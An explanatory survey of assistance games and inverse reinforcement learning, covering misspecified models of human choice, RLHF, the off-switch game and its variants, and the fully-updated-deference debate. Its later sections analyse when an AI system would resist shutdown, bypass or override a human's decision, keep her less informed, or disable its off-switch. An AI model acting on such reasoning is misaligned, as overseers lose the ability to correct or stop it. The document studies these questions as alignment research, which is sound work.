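Designers can take such assumptions from psychology. Some programs model people as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, then estimate both the strength of this bias and the person's preferences. Such a program could infer that the man with the gym membership wants to exercise but gives in to the immediate comfort of staying home. But his attendance record couldn't confirm the assumption, because it would fit equally well if he enjoyed paying for gym memberships.

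Designers may also need to describe how people organise their plans. Russell points out that someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then chooses a sentence, then a word, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. A machine that doesn't know which of these goals she is working on may misunderstand what she does next.

No such description will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. A machine that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake impatience for dislike. Suppose a woman chooses a snack worth 6 now over a dinner worth 10 two steps later. Her discount factor is 0.7 per step, so the dinner is worth only 10 × 0.7², or 4.9, to her now. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the dinner is worth less than 6/0.9², or about 7.4, when she eats it.

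Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this question in general. They measured the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all possible policies in the same order. They concluded that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred preferences.

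The tea drinker shows how this can happen. With a β of 1, a guest who values tea 0.02 more than coffee chooses tea 50.5% of the time, and one who values coffee 0.02 more chooses tea 49.5% of the time. A slight habit of taking the nearest cup could turn one pattern into the other, and a machine that didn't allow for the habit would get the preference backwards. On Skalse and Abate's scale this is the largest possible error, because a machine that maximises a reward function makes the same choice however small the difference in value. The error would hardly matter if the machine were serving one drink, but it might if the machine were planting a million acres of coffee instead of tea.

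Noisy rationality is still a better default assumption than perfect rationality, though it doesn't make the inference safe. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that a machine that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate many kinds. The paper treated two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

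### Options the person never considered

A machine with a correct model of how people choose can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet with more peanuts and an expensive one with flashy packaging. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

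Suppose the robot starts with even odds that she wants good value or flashy packaging, that her preferred packet is worth 1 more to her in either case, and that her β is 5. If the robot wrongly thinks she saw both packets, it becomes 99% sure that she likes flashy packaging. If it knows she saw only one, it stays at 50%, because she would have bought that packet whichever she wanted. A high β makes the robot learn quickly from her choices, but it also makes this mistake worse.

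Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations on small maps with lava, giving the human and the robot different sets of possible routes. The error usually did no harm, because the robot's best route stayed the same. Some errors cancelled out on average. If the human would choose the same route from either set, wrongly adding an option and wrongly omitting it have equal and opposite effects on the outcome.

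The worst errors occurred when the human and the robot each considered routes that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best route. The human then had to demonstrate a route that looked bad to the robot, which might infer the opposite of what she wanted. In one test, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests an ending. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. When the human demonstrated a long route that touched the lava, the robot assumed she had rejected the safer one and badly misjudged her preferences.

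People's beliefs can mislead a machine in the same way. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who wants a robot to press the switch that leads to a safe state but has confused it with the switch that leads to an unsafe one. She writes a reward function that makes the robot press the wrong switch. If the robot suggested a reward function that made it press the right one, she would reject that function. To work out what outcome she expects, the robot has to consider her beliefs as well as her reward function. Machines are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an observer can predict an AI agent in new circumstances when its past behaviour fits several accounts of its beliefs about the world.

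### People who are still finding out what they like

In the basic assistance game, the human knows θ from the start, but real people often have to try things before they know whether they like them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, drops this assumption. In the standard multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler can find out which of several slot machines pays best only by playing them. In the assistive version, the human suggests a machine and the assistant decides which one to play. The human sees the payout, but the assistant sees only her suggestions.

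Suppose a woman is new in town and has two restaurants to choose from. She would enjoy 90% of her meals at the first and 50% at the second. She goes back after a good meal and switches after a bad one. On her own, over time, she eats at the better restaurant five times out of six and enjoys about 83% of her meals. An assistant that makes her bookings can tell from where she suggests eating next whether she liked her last meal. It can therefore learn which restaurant suits her and keep booking it, so that she enjoys about 90% of her meals.

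Chan and colleagues found that people who do better alone don't always do better with an assistant. A person with a cleverer strategy may reveal less about each result. An assistant would also do badly if it treated the woman's early visits as settled preferences when she was still experimenting.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, examines what an observer can infer about such a person without helping her. It considers two kinds of learner. The first kind eventually does nearly as well per step as if she had always taken the best action. An observer can find a good action for her by copying her last one, and will lose hardly any more in total than she does while learning. But the observer can't reliably recover her reward function, because she may settle on thrillers whether she likes them slightly more than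 comedies or much more.

The other learner's estimates of what she likes become accurate, but her choices stay noisily rational. An observer who knows her β can recover her preferences from how often she chooses each option. Suppose β is 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more to her than comedies. If she watches both equally for 100 films and then chooses thrillers 73% of the time for the next 900, the observer would infer a difference of 0.89 from her overall record. After 10,000 films, the estimate would be 0.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the error in this method shrinks in the long run, but a real assistant may not have thousands of choices to learn from. They also assume that her tastes stay the same.

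Researchers have done little to develop the assistive bandit further. The assistant has to track both a person's tastes and what she currently believes about them, which makes the problem much harder to solve. By 2022, AI companies had settled on a simpler method.

### More kinds of evidence

If actions are misleading, a machine could also listen to what people say. The chess player will probably say that she wanted to win, and most people would believe her. Listening to people is useful in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too. A machine could explain her words by supposing that she wanted to lose and always says the opposite of what she wants. It can conclude from her statement that she wanted to win only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say about their wishes.

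Given that assumption, several kinds of evidence are better than one, because they tend to go wrong in different ways. Her blunder came from an oversight that wouldn't affect what she says about it afterwards. But multiplying the odds assumes that the signals are independent given the person's preferences. Suppose a man wrongly believes that a certain brand of eggs comes from free-range hens. He buys the eggs, recommends them and says they are his favourite. With a β of 1 and a difference in value of 1 each time, a machine that treats these as three independent signals becomes 95% sure that he wants those eggs. But all three come from one false belief, and he might stop buying the eggs if he learned the truth.

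### Background knowledge from language models

Companies adopted a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns scores that predict their choices, commonly using the noisily rational rule. RLHF therefore has the same weakness. If raters regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will score confident answers higher. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that the resulting reward function is also opaque, and suggests using IRL to reconstruct what it rewards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the problem to the preferences and errors of the language models themselves.

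Language models may also help with the missing assumptions. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, and people write far more often that chess players overlook things than that they secretly want to lose. A machine that used a language model could draw on these explanations without anyone having to write a theory of human error.

This is the most promising reply to the theorem, though it doesn't refute it. The text is more human behaviour, so a designer who uses it is choosing to trust what people say about each other's motives. That is sensible, and the text is probably a better source of assumptions than any short formula. But people don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study,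 people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A language model's judgements will have to reflect one of these views or some mixture of them.

General knowledge about people can also be wrong about a particular person. Suppose an assistant relies on a language model to set its initial probability that a guest prefers coffee at 95%, but the guest prefers tea. With a β of 1 and a difference in value of 1 between the drinks, that probability is still 87% after the guest chooses tea once and 72% after the second time. It falls below 50% only after the third choice.

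## Why an uncertain machine would let itself be switched off

Someone who reaches for a machine's off switch shows that she would rather it stopped, and a machine that serves her preferences can learn from that. A machine with a fixed objective has reason to disable its switch, because it can't achieve that objective while it is off. Russell argues that a machine serving someone whose preferences it only partly knows has reason to leave the switch working, because she will use it when the machine is about to do something she doesn't want.

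In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would let people switch it off.

### Act, stop or ask

In the off-switch game, an assistant is considering a single action. U is the value of that action to the human, compared with doing nothing. She knows U, but the assistant has only probabilities for it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

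| Option | What happens | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The assistant goes ahead without giving her a chance to stop it | U |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Propose | The assistant explains its plan and waits, and she either allows it or switches the assistant off | U or 0 |

"Act" includes disabling the switch and any other way of getting round her. "Propose" is deference, since it leaves the decision to her.

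Let π be the probability that she allows the action, which can depend on U, and let E stand for an average weighted by the assistant's probabilities. Proposing is then worth E[πU]. Without her, the assistant can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is larger. The difference is its incentive to defer:

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Let G be the contribution of the good possibilities to the average, and L the size of the contribution of the bad ones. Acting is worth G − L. Proposing is worth G, because she removes all the losses. Subtracting the better of G − L and 0 from G leaves:

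Δ = the smaller of G and L

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be negative. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action might be good and might be bad. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds for the same reason that free information never makes the expected result worse.

If the assistant is sure the action is good, L and Δ are both 0. In his 2019 book, Russell writes of a "positive incentive" to allow a shutdown. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the more careful phrase "non-negative incentive", which covers this case.

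### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the game with a personal assistant that could book an expensive hotel. Suppose the hotel is for Alice, and the assistant thinks its value to her, after subtracting the price, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. There is then a 60% chance that the booking would leave her better off, by 30 on average, and a 40% chance that it would leave her worse off, by 20 on average. G is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

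Booking immediately is worth 18 − 8 = 10. Proposing the hotel is worth 18, because Alice turns it down whenever she would regret it. The difference, Δ, is 8, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant should also ask Alice when the range is −60 to 40. Booking is then worth −10 on average, so an assistant that had to decide alone would drop the idea. But there is a 40% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and if she does, it is worth 20 to her on average, so proposing it is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Uncertainty therefore gives the assistant no reason to switch itself off, as long as it can ask.

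Greater confidence weakens the assistant's incentive to propose the hotel rather than book it, but doesn't remove the incentive. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a range of −10 to 90, which makes the assistant 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still proposes, but gains only half a unit by doing so.

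Russell points out that Alice's time is valuable, so a sensible assistant will subtract a penalty for interrupting her. In the first example it will ask unless the penalty is more than 8, but in Neth's it will stop asking once the penalty exceeds the half unit gained by asking. Russell says that if Alice is very bad-tempered about interruptions, she shouldn't be surprised when the assistant sometimes does things she dislikes.

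### A person and a bolt of lightning

Suppose a thunderstorm has a 40% chance of cutting the power before the assistant can book the first hotel, the same as the chance of Alice turning it down. Waiting for the storm to pass is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking immediately, because the storm is as likely to prevent a good booking as a bad one, whereas Alice prevents only bad ones.

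The general formula separates the two effects:

E[πU] = E[π] × E[U] + covariance of π and U

The covariance measures how strongly Alice's permission goes with the value of the action. It is 0 for lightning and 12 for Alice, which makes the totals 6 and 18. The assistant therefore has a reason to install a lightning conductor but not to disconnect Alice's switch.

The argument fails if the designers model Alice's decision as a random event. The assistant would then at best be indifferent between waiting for her decision and acting without it. Soares and colleagues (2015) had earlier looked for a way to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most they could achieve was also indifference, in this case between the machine disabling its switch and switching itself off.

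*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) mentions other ways to protect an off-switch, such as building machines that can't learn that shutdown is possible or machines that prefer to be off. The logician Moshe Vardi has suggested adding a prohibition to the goal, such as "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell replies that a robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. A capable machine with a reason to stay on would find loopholes in a prohibition, just as people who want to avoid tax find them in tax law. In the off-switch game the assistant has no such reason, because letting Alice decide is worth more to it than deciding for itself.

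This depends on the assistant caring about Alice's utility. If it were pursuing some other goal and was unsure what that goal was, it would learn nothing useful from her reaching for the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI to optimise a human's utility is a difficult open problem, and offers a method meant to make a machine with any goal accept shutdown. The objection is fair, because the off-switch theorem describes what a machine built on Russell's principles would do but not how to build one.

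### People who press the switch by mistake

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Russell says that an assistant will defer less to a person who often makes mistakes, but doesn't work out how often is too often for the hotel. The following extension is not in the book or the original paper, but it needs only a little more arithmetic. Suppose Alice makes the wrong decision at random with probability e. She then keeps only a share 1 − e of the gains and lets through a share e of the losses:

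value of proposing = 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

If she is wrong 10% of the time, proposing is worth 15.4. If she is wrong 30% of the time, it is worth 10.2, barely more than booking without asking her. The advantage disappears when her error rate, e, reaches 8/26, or about 0.31.

For any range of values, the assistant should ask only if e is below the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L. That limit is never above one half, so Alice must be right more than half the time. It is close to zero when either G or L is much larger than the other, so an assistant that is already fairly sure of the answer should defer only to someone very reliable.

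Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the human as noisily rational, meaning that she seldom errs when much is at stake. Suppose Alice makes the wrong decision 27% of the time about a hotel worth 10 or −10 to her. She is then wrong only 5% of the time about one worth 30 or −30, and about 14% of the time over the whole range from −40 to 60. Proposing is worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made mistakes at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes.

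Their second theorem covers an assistant whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × probability of a correction

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. A correction is a decision that overrules what the assistant would have done alone. She corrects the assistant by switching it off if μ is positive and by letting it go ahead if μ is negative.

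The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive or zero, the alternative to proposing is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from E[πU] gives σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she switches the assistant off. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the probability that she lets it go ahead.

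The second term in the theorem is what corrections would lose if they came at random, like lightning. The first is what the assistant gains because they don't. With a mean of 10, the incentive works out as follows:

| The human | Δ when σ is 10 | Δ when σ is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Noisily rational, wrong 27% of the time when 10 is at stake | −1.3 | 6.0 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | −5 | −5 |

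More uncertainty makes the assistant willing to put up with more mistakes, but no amount of it makes a coin toss worth waiting for.

An assistant that is certain of U is at the other extreme. If U is positive, Δ = −U(1 − π), which is the loss from a mistaken shutdown. If U is negative, Δ = Uπ, which is the loss from mistaken permission. (The paper swaps these two cases, and also those in its proof of the second theorem, although the theorem is correct.) Neither value can be above zero, so any chance that Alice will make a mistake gives the assistant a reason to decide without consulting her. For example, if the assistant is sure that a hotel is worth 20 to Alice, a 5% chance that she will turn it down by mistake makes proposing it worth 1 less than booking it.

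### The toddler in the car

Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has very good information about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault in its driving or respond to one sensibly. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The example depends on the child's limited reasoning, so it doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

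Suppose the car assigns a 99% probability to completing the journey being worth 10 more than stopping, and a 1% probability to a fault that makes it worth 100 less. G is then 9.9 and L is 1, so the car should let the passenger decide only if she is wrong less than 1/10.9 of the time, or about 9%. An attentive adult might be wrong that rarely, but a toddler who presses buttons at random is wrong half the time, so the car should not let the toddler decide.

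The example is convincing, but it shows that the game doesn't provide a switch that always works. The car's reason for ignoring the child would also give a more capable machine reason to ignore adults whose judgement it thought poor, even if it was wrong about them.

Some researchers therefore want machines to shut down on request, whatever the machines think of the request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which a machine shuts down when someone presses the button and never tries to prevent or cause the press. The paper relaxes this version by allowing the right behaviour to vary with the circumstances, and it permits a machine to encourage people to shut it down if continuing would lead to catastrophe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays within the assistance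 game but adds a separate shutdown instruction to every action. The human's preferences about shutdown are then meant to be independent of her other preferences. They are not independent in the off-switch game, because her only reason for switching the assistant off is that she dislikes its plan.

### Why not make machines very uncertain?

Uncertainty can make an assistant defer, but the assistant also needs to know enough about a person's goals to suggest something worth approving. Making it as uncertain as possible would therefore make it less useful.

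Suppose Alice would like one of two hotels, worth 10 to her, and dislike the other, worth −10. The assistant is 80% sure which one she would like, based on its evidence, and can make only one suggestion. Booking the likelier hotel is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Proposing it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because Alice can decline the wrong hotel, which is worth 0. Δ is therefore 8 − 6 = 2. If the designer makes the assistant disregard its evidence, booking either hotel is worth 0 and proposing one is worth 5. Δ rises to 5, but Alice gets 5 on average instead of 8.

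If Alice likes just one of five hotels, an assistant that ignores its evidence will suggest the right one a fifth of the time. She then gets only 2 on average, and Δ is also 2, no higher than it was with the evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation. A designer programmed an assistant for customers with varying tastes, and the assistant received a noisy estimate of what each customer wanted. It was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, more so when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers expect oversight to become harder to encourage as machines make more complex decisions.

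### Agreeable people and hasty ones

Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumptions of normal distributions and noisy rationality, which are convenient for proofs but not necessary. They represent a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is reversed with some probability, in which case she deliberately picks the worse option. This lets them use ordinary game theory, but it treats each of her mistakes as a conflict with the assistant.

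They conclude that the assistant's best move depends on five numbers. For the hotel, three of these are the 60% chance that Alice would like it, the average gain of 30 if she would, and the average loss of 20 if she wouldn't. The other two are the chance that she allows a good booking, r⁺, and the chance that she stops a bad one, r⁻. Proposing is worth:

0.6 × r⁺ × 30 − 0.4 × (1 − r⁻) × 20

The theorem as printed has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, but the proof uses the correct quantity. Different habits then give very different results, although booking without asking is always worth 10:

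| Alice's habit | Good bookings allowed | Bad bookings stopped | Value of proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| Finds it hard to say no | 100% | 50% | 14 |
| Agrees to everything | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Says no too readily | 50% | 100% | 9 |

An assistant that expects its plan to be good has the most reason to bypass people who use the off switch too freely, because they often say no to good plans. It loses nothing by asking someone too agreeable, since at worst she lets it do what it would have done anyway.

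Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any belief and any pattern of mistakes, which is too strong. The five numbers are enough only if Alice's mistakes are as common for large gains and losses as for small ones. If she is noisily rational and wrong 27% of the time when 10 is at stake, the formula gives 14.6 as the value of proposing, but the correct value is 16.5. The formula undervalues asking someone who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

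*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier version of the problem as a Bayesian game doesn't fit Russell's principles, because the robot never learns the human's preferences. The paper instead treats the human's response as a message about those preferences. This change wouldn't affect the best move in a single decision, but it would matter for an assistant with more trips to plan.

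### When "no" might not mean no

Neth drops the assumption that the assistant can be sure of learning what Alice really wants. The assistant may mishear her over a bad connection, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. In the example with a range of −10 to 90, if her answer is misleading with probability e, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant does better by booking without asking once e is above about 1.2%.

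Neth uses this example to show that wanting to learn isn't the same as being willing to defer. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading. If Alice says no, the probability that she would dislike the hotel rises from 10% to about 84%. But she would lose only 5 on average if she disliked it and gain 45 if she liked it, so booking it is still worth 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5, or about 3. Listening to her does no harm, because an assistant free to decide afterward would book the hotel anyway. Deferring means accepting her answer, and doing so is worth slightly less than 40.

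One reply is that the assistant is behaving sensibly, since it was so sure she would like the hotel that her refusal is quite likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over them may be just as hard.

Neth adapts a more alarming example from Russell, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubts that it will understand our answer, it may go ahead without asking. A large possible loss offers some protection. If the machine assigns the plan a 99% chance of a gain of 10 and a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000, acting has an expected value of 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so the machine would never act on its own judgement, however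 unreliable our answers were. The danger comes from a prior that gives too little weight to how much people might hate an orange sky, which is the kind of mistake Neth has in mind.

Neth also questions whether machines will value information at all. The usual theorem that free information is worth having applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating requires too much computation in large problems, so real machines will have to approximate it. Neth argues that a machine that allows for errors in its own updating can have good reason to refuse free information. A machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can also have good reason to refuse it, because the information might mislead it.

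This objection has less force against the original game. If Alice is always right and her decision takes effect automatically, proposing does at least as well as acting or switching off for every possible value of U. A cautious machine therefore loses nothing by asking, and it can obey her without updating its beliefs. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the distinction between obeying her answer and learning from it makes no difference there. That distinction matters once her answers can mislead. A machine that judged each option by its worst outcome would then do nothing, since Alice might approve a bad hotel by mistake.

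Neth concludes that provably beneficial AI faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real machines, while weaker assumptions hold more widely but prove little. This is a good argument against a guarantee that machines will defer, but it doesn't show that they would usually refuse to. Neth allows that they might usually defer, but replies that one failure could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible.

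### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, Alice knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and both players still share the same payoff, but each sees only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Another program writes the code for this, which may be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 of her operating system or modern code that works only on version 2.0. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

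| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing from being asked. With version 1.0 she should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and with version 2.0 she should agree, because running it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

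They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can now infer from a question that the code is modern, so she refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking, and it requires the assistant to bypass a perfectly rational human half the time. In one case out of four, it runs code that she would have stopped if she had known what it was.

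Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. The assistant can therefore always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, even if neither of them knows the whole situation, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

It would be natural to conclude that giving the human more information always makes the assistant defer more, but another example shows otherwise. There are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

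| Her operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only if the version is 2.0, for an average payoff of 6/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask about code B. She then refuses only if the version is 1.0, and the average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Seeing the whole number makes it more useful for her to learn that the code is B, and she can infer that from being asked only if the assistant doesn't ask about code A.

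The assistant could fix this by telling her what it knows. If it could say which code it had in the first example, she could make the right decision every time. The average payoff would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues confirm that this works when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But when it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

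These results don't depend on people inferring anything from the assistant's questions. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who decides based only on what she can see herself, a case they think is more realistic. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer less. It can also reduce the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

The best strategies in these examples serve the human's payoff by definition. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, which makes it more worrying if the assistant maximises it by avoiding the off switch. They don't know how often such situations arise in practice. They also make several simplifying assumptions, including that there is only one decision and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff.

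*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and gives the assistant a small set of utilities chosen to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. The paper proves that these utilities are sufficient in the adapted game, without relying on uncertainty about the human's payoff to produce deference. This is closer to building in respect for the switch, which Russell had hoped would follow from that uncertainty.

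### Other ways to find out

The original game is also limited, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out, because the human's use of the off switch is the only source of information about U. If the assistant has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

Suppose Alice is wrong about hotels 10% of the time, so that proposing one is worth 15.4. Her assistant could instead read her old travel diaries, learn exactly what she would think of the hotel, and book it only if she would like it, which is worth 18. If she might cancel the plan by mistake while the assistant was reading, it would have a reason to stop her. Even if she never made a mistake, asking her would be worth no more than reading the diaries.

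*The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on where a machine gets its information and how well calibrated it is. An assistant that had already learned all it could about Alice's preferences would gain nothing from her decision. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

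## When learning ends or the model of the human is wrong

An assistant that has finished learning Alice's preferences will resist being switched off when it thinks she is making a mistake. This does little harm if it has learned her preferences correctly, because it will resist only when she is in fact mistaken. But if it has settled on the wrong preferences, she won't be able to switch it off when it acts against what she wants.

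### The argument, premise by premise

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes a machine that considers three objectives possible. No single outcome is good under all three. The machine begins pursuing the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first objective is wrong and the other two are equally likely.

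Suppose the machine has two equally likely objectives to choose from, and would achieve 100 by pursuing the correct one and nothing by pursuing the wrong one. Guessing is then worth 50 on average. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue what they want themselves, less efficiently, and achieve 60, so it should shut down. With ten equally likely objectives, guessing would be worth only 10, and the machine should shut down even if people would achieve only 11.

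Arbital then adds another option. The machine can stop people from pressing the button, study them until it knows which objective is correct, and pursue that. If the studying uses up 5, this is worth 95, far more than shutting down. The general argument has five steps:

1. The machine defers because it believes that what people do reflects the objective it is trying to achieve.
2. If so, it can also learn the objective by watching people or asking them questions.
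3. Eventually it runs out of evidence worth collecting. It then averages over any remaining uncertainty, which gives it, in effect, a fixed objective.
4. A machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist shutdown if it expects people to achieve less of that objective without it.
5. A machine that foresees all this has the same reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Designers might try to block the second step by making the machine believe that it can't learn anything from people. Arbital argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. If people's behaviour has no connection with the correct objective, the machine gains nothing by letting them take over. If their behaviour is uninformative because it serves every objective the machine still considers possible fairly well, the machine can probably find something that serves all those objectives better.

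The same reasoning applies to the machine's prior and its rules for learning. Programmers who discovered a fault in the prior would want to replace it, but the machine would judge the replacement by the conclusions it expects to reach from its current prior.

### How a machine can settle on the wrong answer

None of this matters if the machine ends up with the right objective. According to Arbital, designers could then let it improve itself at any speed. The danger is that its prior excludes the true objective, or that its model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour is false, since more evidence would correct neither error.

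Suppose Alice wants her garden left wild for the bees, but her gardening robot considers only two possibilities, a neat lawn and a vegetable patch, and starts with even odds. Three times it sees her walk round a clump of nettles instead of pulling it up. Each time, the chance of her doing this was 1% if she wanted a lawn and 0.1% if she wanted vegetables. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the lawn by ten, so the robot ends up 99.9% sure that she wants a lawn. Yet the chance of seeing all three observations if she wanted a lawn was one in a million. Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities in the prior with one another, so the result doesn't show whether all of them fit the evidence badly.

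If the prior had given the wild garden even one chance in a million, and Alice would spare the nettles 90% of the time if she wanted a wild garden, the same three observations would have raised its probability to 59%. Evidence can raise a very small prior probability, but a prior of zero stays at zero because updating only multiplies it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raised an early version of this objection. It describes a machine designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction while uncertain what satisfies them. The programmers expect to correct the machine by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

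### The dispute between Berkeley and MIRI

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander put the objection to Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had raised it. His Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains it with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell the machine that it will never be sure of the colour unless it lets them switch it off and sees what they make. Instead, it asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it no longer needs them. The machine was unsure only about the colour, so it never asks whether people want the paperclips.

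Russell replied that a machine could be certain of such a bad objective only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. With a broad prior, the machine would gradually converge on the truth, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop listening once it expected further evidence not to be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain.

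Russell also questioned staying on to learn more. If the machine plans only to observe, and this is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem. If the plan might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, then it is an action like any other, and the machine should ask first. This reply depends on the machine's prior including people's wish to stay in control. With the earlier figures, if the machine believed that overruling people would itself be a loss of 40 to them, resisting would be worth 95 − 40 = 55, and it would accept shutdown for 60. If its prior ignored that wish, it would still resist.

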